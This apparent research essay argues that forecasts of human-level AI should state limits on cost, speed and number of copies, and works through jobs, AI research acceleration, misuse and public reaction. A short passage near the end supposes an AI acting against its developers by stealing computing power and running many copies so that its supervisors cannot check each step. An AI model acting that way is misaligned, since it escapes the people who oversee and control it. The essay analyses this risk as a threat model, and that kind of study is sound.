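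Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the 16% on the computing power of the brain, which they put at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of that. They judged computers to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve by at most about 100 times in 15 years. Their starting point is very uncertain, since their estimate for the brain is at least 100,000 times as high as the one Dennett cited in 1987.

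The 16% now looks too low because of progress in algorithms. The hardware forecast, a hundredfold improvement in 15 years, is about 1.36 times a year, which is close to the hardware trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. But they attribute a further fall in cost of about 3 times a year to better algorithms. Suppose the first AGI arrives in 2033 and has ten years to get below $25 an hour. It could cost at most about $540 an hour on arrival with hardware progress alone, or about $1.5 million with algorithmic progress alone.

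We can't assume that such progress will last until 2043. Agents that already work for less than $25 an hour don't meet the condition, because that price applies only to the tasks they can do. But they show that a lot of skilled work needs far less computing power than an estimate based on the brain would suggest.

### Whether slow systems speed up as quickly

A cheap but slow system has to get faster to match the person. The same formula gives the number of years this takes, with the time ratio in place of the cost ratio and the yearly speed-up in place of the price fall. If a system with a time ratio of 5 gets five times faster each year, it matches the person in one year. If it gets only 1.5 times faster each year, it takes about four years.

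None of the price studies above measures this speed-up. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider of each model, which may also be a slow one, so the rate they found for prices doesn't apply to delivery times.

Some causes of falling prices also make systems faster. A smaller model reads fewer parameters for each token, and a model that reasons more concisely writes fewer tokens. In Epoch's FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 in eight months, and the cost fell by a factor of three. If both models wrote at the same speed and ran the same number of problems at once, the waiting time also fell by a factor of 8.6. But GPT-5.2 may have written more slowly, and one comparison can't establish a trend.

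Other causes lower only the price. When competition forces a company to accept a smaller profit, the client pays less for a report that takes just as long. Filling a half-empty server with more users has a similar effect.

Falling prices can still help a client get work done faster. In the earlier example based on OpenAI's prices, a report cost $400 and took 35 days with Batch, or cost $4,800 and took 2.5 hours with Ultrafast. If the price of every service fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, Ultrafast would cost $400 after 1.1 to 1.5 years, and the client could get the report the same day for what Batch originally cost.

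That works only if the system spends all its time computing. Suppose 5 of the 35 days go to waiting for people to answer questions. To deliver in seven days, the system has to cut the other 30 days to two, which means computing 15 times faster instead of five. If the answers take seven days or more, no increase in computing speed will make the system as fast as the person.

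## Which combinations matter for jobs, for AI research and for danger

Which definition of human-level AI is relevant depends on the question, and AI Impacts divides the questions mainly by cost. It treats human-level AI at human cost as the relevant notion for AI replacing workers, for very fast economic growth, and for "legitimate AI development ramping up into an intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. It treats human-level AI at any cost as the relevant notion for how people will respond to such a machine, and for whether the machine would use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction.

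AI Impacts states this division without arguing for it. Its any-cost notion also allows any speed, but neither specifies the number of copies. Both speed and the number of copies can change which machines matter for a given purpose.

### Jobs and growth

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims assessors. Eighty handle routine claims, and customers wait six weeks for an answer because of the backlog. The other 20 handle emergencies, such as a family that needs a hotel tonight because their house has flooded.

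A system that costs a tenth as much as an assessor and takes five weeks per claim could start on every routine claim the day the claim arrived. Customers would hear back a week sooner, even though the system is far slower than an assessor once work on a claim begins. The insurer could replace up to 80 people but would still need the other 20. A rule that limits only cost therefore works fairly well here, because a slow system that could take most of the jobs still counts as human-level.

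A system that costs three times as much as an assessor but answers within minutes would lose money on routine claims. The insurer might still buy it for emergencies, where each night of delay adds to the hotel bill. Likewise, the $12,000 report is a better deal than hiring the person only for clients who lose more than $1,333 a day by waiting, so it would first affect rush work. A forecast that counts only systems costing no more than a person would miss those early job losses, though they would probably be a small share of the total.

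AI would have to do more to cause very fast growth than to cause job losses. In a draft paper, the economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy that gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas. Growth speeds up, but output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the speed-up. The gains are this small mainly because of what they call "weak links": the tasks people still do limit output even when machines do most of the others.

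Urgent work could be a weak link of this kind. Suppose people spend half their working time on tasks that can wait and half on tasks that can't, and the economy needs both in fixed proportions. If slow systems did all the tasks that can wait for free, people could spend all their time on the urgent ones. Output would double, then stop growing until something could do the urgent tasks too. Cheap but slow systems could therefore transform the labour market without producing the sustained, very fast growth that AI Impacts has in mind.

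### How many copies the chips can run

A system can be cheap and still too scarce to replace many people. Suppose the price of each AI report covers only chips, at $2 an hour. The slow system's $400 report then uses 200 chip-hours, and the fast system's $12,000 report uses 6,000. Ten million chips running all week supply 1.68 billion chip-hours. Since a person writes one report a week, those chips could replace 8.4 million writers with the slow system but only 280,000 with the fast one.

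If clients wanted more slow reports than that, chip owners could raise the rent. At $20 an hour, a slow report would cost $4,000, the same as the person's. A cost ratio measured on one report may therefore not hold for millions. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* recommends treating availability as a separate question from cost for this reason, and notes that expanding chip production can take many years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, similarly separates the share of tasks that AI can do from the number of "digital worker" equivalents available to do them, though the stock of effective computing power determines both.

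AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model for forecasting AI progress, includes a milestone with an explicit limit of this kind. The milestone is an AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though it only has to be able to do any 10% of the jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. If the computing power needed grows in proportion to the number of jobs, doing all 95% at once could take 4.75 times as much as the country has. An AI could therefore meet this milestone years before most remote workers lost their jobs.

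The number of copies needed also depends on the purpose. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* suggests that a few expert-level systems in a single laboratory might be enough to design a biological weapon. For AI to significantly speed up its own development might take thousands or millions of virtual workers. Massive changes to the economy would take many millions of AI workers, probably with robot bodies.

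### Ten copies or ten times the speed

For AI research, speed and copies are not interchangeable. Growth economists often describe the pace of research with a formula that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI:

rate of improvement = L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1 − β</sup>

L is the number of researchers, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. β reflects how quickly further improvements get harder to find. λ reflects how well researchers can work in parallel. Doubling the staff doubles the pace if λ is 1, but has less effect if λ is lower, because some of the extra people duplicate work or wait for each other's results.

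At λ = 0.5, ten researchers achieve 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.2 times as much as one. One researcher who does everything ten times faster fits ten years of research into each year and so achieves up to ten times as much. Matching that with researchers at normal speed would take 100 of them. For n copies that each work s times as fast as a person:

research effort = s × n<sup>λ</sup>

The AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption for programmers. In its model, multiplying the number of programmers by N is equivalent to making one programmer roughly √N times as fast.

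This formula has a surprising consequence for the two mixed systems. Suppose the report is a piece of AI research, and a laboratory wants the same research effort that it gets from its human team. The cost of using AI, as a fraction of the team's pay, is:

relative cost = cost ratio × time ratio<sup>(1/λ) − 1</sup>

| λ | Slow system (cost ratio 0.1, time ratio 5) | Fast system (cost ratio 3, time ratio 1/7) |
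|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 |

At λ = 0.5, one copy of the fast system replaces 49 people and costs as much as 21, although it costs three times as much as a person per task. A rule that requires human cost per task would exclude this system, but it could start the "legitimate" acceleration for which AI Impacts says human cost is the relevant concept. The slow system would also be worth using, with 25 copies replacing each person. Both systems beat the human team for λ between about 0.41 and 0.64.

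When λ = 0.5, the relative cost is the product of the two ratios, so that product is the right score for a laboratory, though it is generally a poor one for clients.

The fast system's advantage disappears quickly if it has to wait for experiments. Suppose a researcher spends half their time waiting for training runs, which take just as long when the system orders them. By Amdahl's law, a system that thinks seven times as fast then works only 1.75 times as fast overall, so it matches about three people instead of 49. At 1.75 pieces of work a week, it costs $21,000 a week, while the three people cost about $12,250.

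The formula is also doubtful for very large numbers of copies. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the formula implies research can go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. But no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need to find, make and test several rounds of changes. Trammell argues that the tools for dividing and coordinating work limit how many researchers are useful at any one time, and that progress depends on how quickly this limit rises.

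AI copies might have a higher ceiling than people. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experimental results. But they also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. So λ could be higher or lower for AI researchers than for people, and he says hardly anyone has studied the question. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed period.

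### What the research milestones require

Forecasters who care about AI research have defined several milestones, and these differ more on speed and copies than the general definitions of AGI do.

The most demanding definition comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the scenario's "superhuman coder" as an AI that a company could run on 5% of its computing budget, with 30 agents for each of its human research engineers. Each agent must complete coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The speed refers to finished tasks, so an agent that writes code 30 times as fast but makes many false starts would not qualify.

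In December 2025, the AI Futures Project switched to a weaker milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, using 5% of the company's computing power, and keep the work going as fast as human coders would without AI. The definition doesn't specify the number of agents or the speed of each one.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a shorter definition: the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's next update uses almost the same words. The definition still compares AI alone with people alone, but the company decides how to weigh cost, speed and quality.

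| Milestone | Speed | Copies | Cost or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 30 times the best engineer | 30 per human engineer | 5% of the company's computing budget |
| Automated coder (2025) | Staff's combined pace | No fixed number | 5% of the company's computing power |
| Automated coder (2026 short form) | Company's judgement | Company's judgement | Company's judgement |
| Superhuman AI researcher | No fixed speed | No fixed number | 1% for research decisions, 5% for coding |
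| R&D automatability | No limit | No limit | Equal to human cost |

The AI Futures Project's next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which must qualify as an automated coder and be as good as the company's best human at choosing and interpreting experiments. The term in the last row comes from Cunningham and colleagues and refers to AI that can make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost".

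A budget set as a share of computing power can allow very different prices. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and employs 1,000 engineers. Five percent of the computing budget is $500 million, so an automated coder can cost up to $500,000 for each engineer it replaces. If an engineer costs $400,000, the coder can qualify with a cost ratio of 1.25. A superhuman coder has to do the work of 900,000 engineers on the same budget, so it can cost at most about $556 per engineer-year. If the company doubles its computing budget and hires nobody, both limits double.

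The slow and fast systems could therefore qualify as automated coders if they had the skills, but neither is quick enough to be a superhuman coder. At λ = 0.5, a company with 1,000 coders would need 25,000 copies of the slow system or about 20 of the fast one.

Lifland estimated that the stricter milestone, running 30 times as many agents at 30 times the speed, would arrive 6.9 months after AI can code at human cost and speed, with an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months. Jurkovic estimated 6 months, and the combined estimate of two professional forecasters was 13.5 months. Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates look optimistic, because a 30-fold fall in price alone would take 18 to 25 months if prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as Gundlach and colleagues measured. It would take over nine months even at the 75-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores.

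Other descriptions set no such conditions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses systems "capable of fully building their own successors". That description would include a system that took ten years to build its successor and cost far more than the human staff, even though such a system would not speed up AI research.

### Whether better AI speeds up research enough

Reaching one of these milestones need not lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or training compute. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and multiply three numbers:

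1. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The extra research effort from one more ECI point is unknown, so call it x.
3. Each 2.7-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires x to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. A new model that scores one point higher than the last would have to raise research productivity by more than that.

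To estimate the current value, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The 15% threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain.

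The 9% is probably too high. It relies on staff judging their own productivity, and faster work by people raises total research effort by less when research also depends on computing power. But it is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is currently too weak but appears to be strengthening.

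Cost enters the model through the laboratory's research budget. In one version, x equals the share of that budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a factor that older studies put at 0.15 to 0.3. For x to reach 15%, the laboratory would have to spend about half of the budget on running AI if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15. The share laboratories actually spend is not public, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher spending roughly $600 a day on AI in late August, up from about $50 in April. The August rate comes to $150,000 over 250 working days. So at least one laboratory will pay a lot for AI in research, but neither the growth in computing nor the spending shows how much research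 the money buys.

AI systems that do research also need the chips that experiments run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. An AI researcher that is expensive to run could slow research by leaving fewer chips for experiments, even if its ideas are good.

The length of each development cycle matters too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates whether an improvement grows or shrinks from one generation of AI to the next, and lists cycle duration among the things to measure. An improvement that grows by 20% with each generation would be about six times as large after ten generations. That would take two and a half years if each generation lasted three months, but twelve and a half years if the AI systems doing the research were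 slow and each generation lasted 15 months.

Faster progress in AI research would not necessarily affect the job market. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, while its usefulness elsewhere grows much more slowly. A forecast about research and one about jobs could then come true many years apart, even if both used the same limits on cost and speed.

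### Public reaction

AI Impacts' claim that people would respond to a human-level machine whatever it cost is plausible for governments. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* cites the first nuclear test, in 1945, which had immediate military and political effects although only one device had exploded. A single very expensive AI that could do any scientist's job might have similar effects. According to the post, however, AGI is unlikely to have such a clear starting moment, because cost, speed and reliability will improve gradually.

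Recent events suggest that both AI's capabilities and its widespread use can provoke some public reaction. Cunningham and colleagues mention the Trump administration's policy reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model, which seems to have been a response to what the model could do. The administration had largely left AI companies alone before then. They also cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Local opponents of data centres are reacting to how widely companies use AI, which depends on cost. Forecasts of public reaction therefore need to specify whose reaction they cover.

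### When one expensive run is enough

The cost ratio is often the wrong measure of danger. It compares the AI with a person who would do the same work for pay, but most qualified people would refuse to help design a weapon, and some would report the request. If nobody will do the work at any wage, there is no human wage to compare with, and a government might pay a hundred times an ordinary scientist's salary for an AI that will do it.

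One run may also be enough, because a weapon design can be copied once it exists, whereas a client who wants a weekly report has to pay every week. Trammell says of research in general that a second copy of the same blueprint adds nothing. The limit is therefore the total amount an actor can spend. If an AI needs $10 million to produce a dangerous design, a government and perhaps a large criminal group could pay for it, but most individuals could not. If the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it would be between $10,000 and $80,000 after three years, and many more people could pay it. A forecast about misuse should state the budget and the kind of actor instead of requiring that the AI match human cost.

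Some harms depend on AI being cheap. Suppose a fraudster earns an average of 50 cents for each person an AI contacts. If each contact costs $1, the scheme loses money however large it gets. At 10 cents, contacting a million people makes a profit of $400,000. For crimes like this, a warning based on AI Impacts' any-cost rule would come too early.

Slowness protects people when a dangerous project can be detected while it is under way or depends on a temporary opportunity. Suppose defenders have a 3% chance of discovering an intrusion on each day it continues. An attacker who needs ten days escapes discovery about 74% of the time, while one who needs fifty days escapes only about 22% of the time. If the defenders repair the weakness after two weeks, the slower attacker fails even if nobody notices the intrusion.

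Slowness gives much less protection when the work happens in private. A group that designs a weapon on its own computers can wait 50 days as easily as ten, and the delay helps only if others use the time to prepare. Physical steps may still cause delays. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* notes that systems used to design a biological weapon would also have to understand how to produce and spread it, not just how to make it more lethal in theory.

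Another danger is an AI that acts against its developers. If it had to rent chips, it would need to earn at least as much as it cost to run, which suggests a rule close to the human-cost one. If it stole computing power, it would not need to cover its costs, which is a good reason for AI Impacts to link illicit action with the any-cost notion. The number of chips it could steal would still limit how many copies it could run. Slow operation would also give supervisors longer to check each step, unless so many copies ran at once that they took as many steps per day as a faster system.

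Anthropic warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid progress would leave less time to put safeguards in place. The relevant forecast for this risk is the one about AI research, where a fast system can matter even if it costs several times as much as a human.

### Comparing forecasts with different definitions

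If every purpose has its own definition of human-level AI, people may no longer be able to compare forecasts. If one forecaster gives 2030 as the date for dangerous research and another gives 2040 for lost jobs, the two dates don't contradict each other or help anyone judge who forecasts better. A forecaster whose date passed could also claim to have meant a different purpose.

Forecasts of when "recursive self-improvement" will begin use the same term for different events. Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for AI development without people, according to a METR (2026) note by two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That paper avoids the term in its technical analysis and defines "self-sustaining acceleration" instead.

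Forecasters can make different definitions comparable by stating the cost and speed each requires and estimating the gap between them. Lifland and Jurkovic did this when they estimated how many months would separate AI that matches human cost and speed from AI that meets their 30-fold requirements. Anyone who accepts Lifland's estimate can add 6.9 months to a date for the first to get a date for the second, although its interval of 1 to 48 months makes the result very uncertain.

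Forecasters who adopt a new definition can also keep forecasting under the old one. When the AI Futures Project changed its main milestone to the automated coder, it still used its new model to forecast the superhuman coder. With median settings, the date moved to December 2031, from January 2027 or September 2028 depending on the version of the old model. Because the milestone was the same, readers could see that the delay came from the new model and not from a new definition. Comparing the old date for the superhuman coder with the new date for the automated coder would have hidden part of that delay.

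Splitting a survey's respondents among more definitions leaves fewer answers for each. If Grace and colleagues had divided their 1,714 respondents among ten definitions, each would have had only about 170 answers. A few shared milestones with stated limits on cost, speed and number of copies would be more useful than a separate definition for every forecaster.
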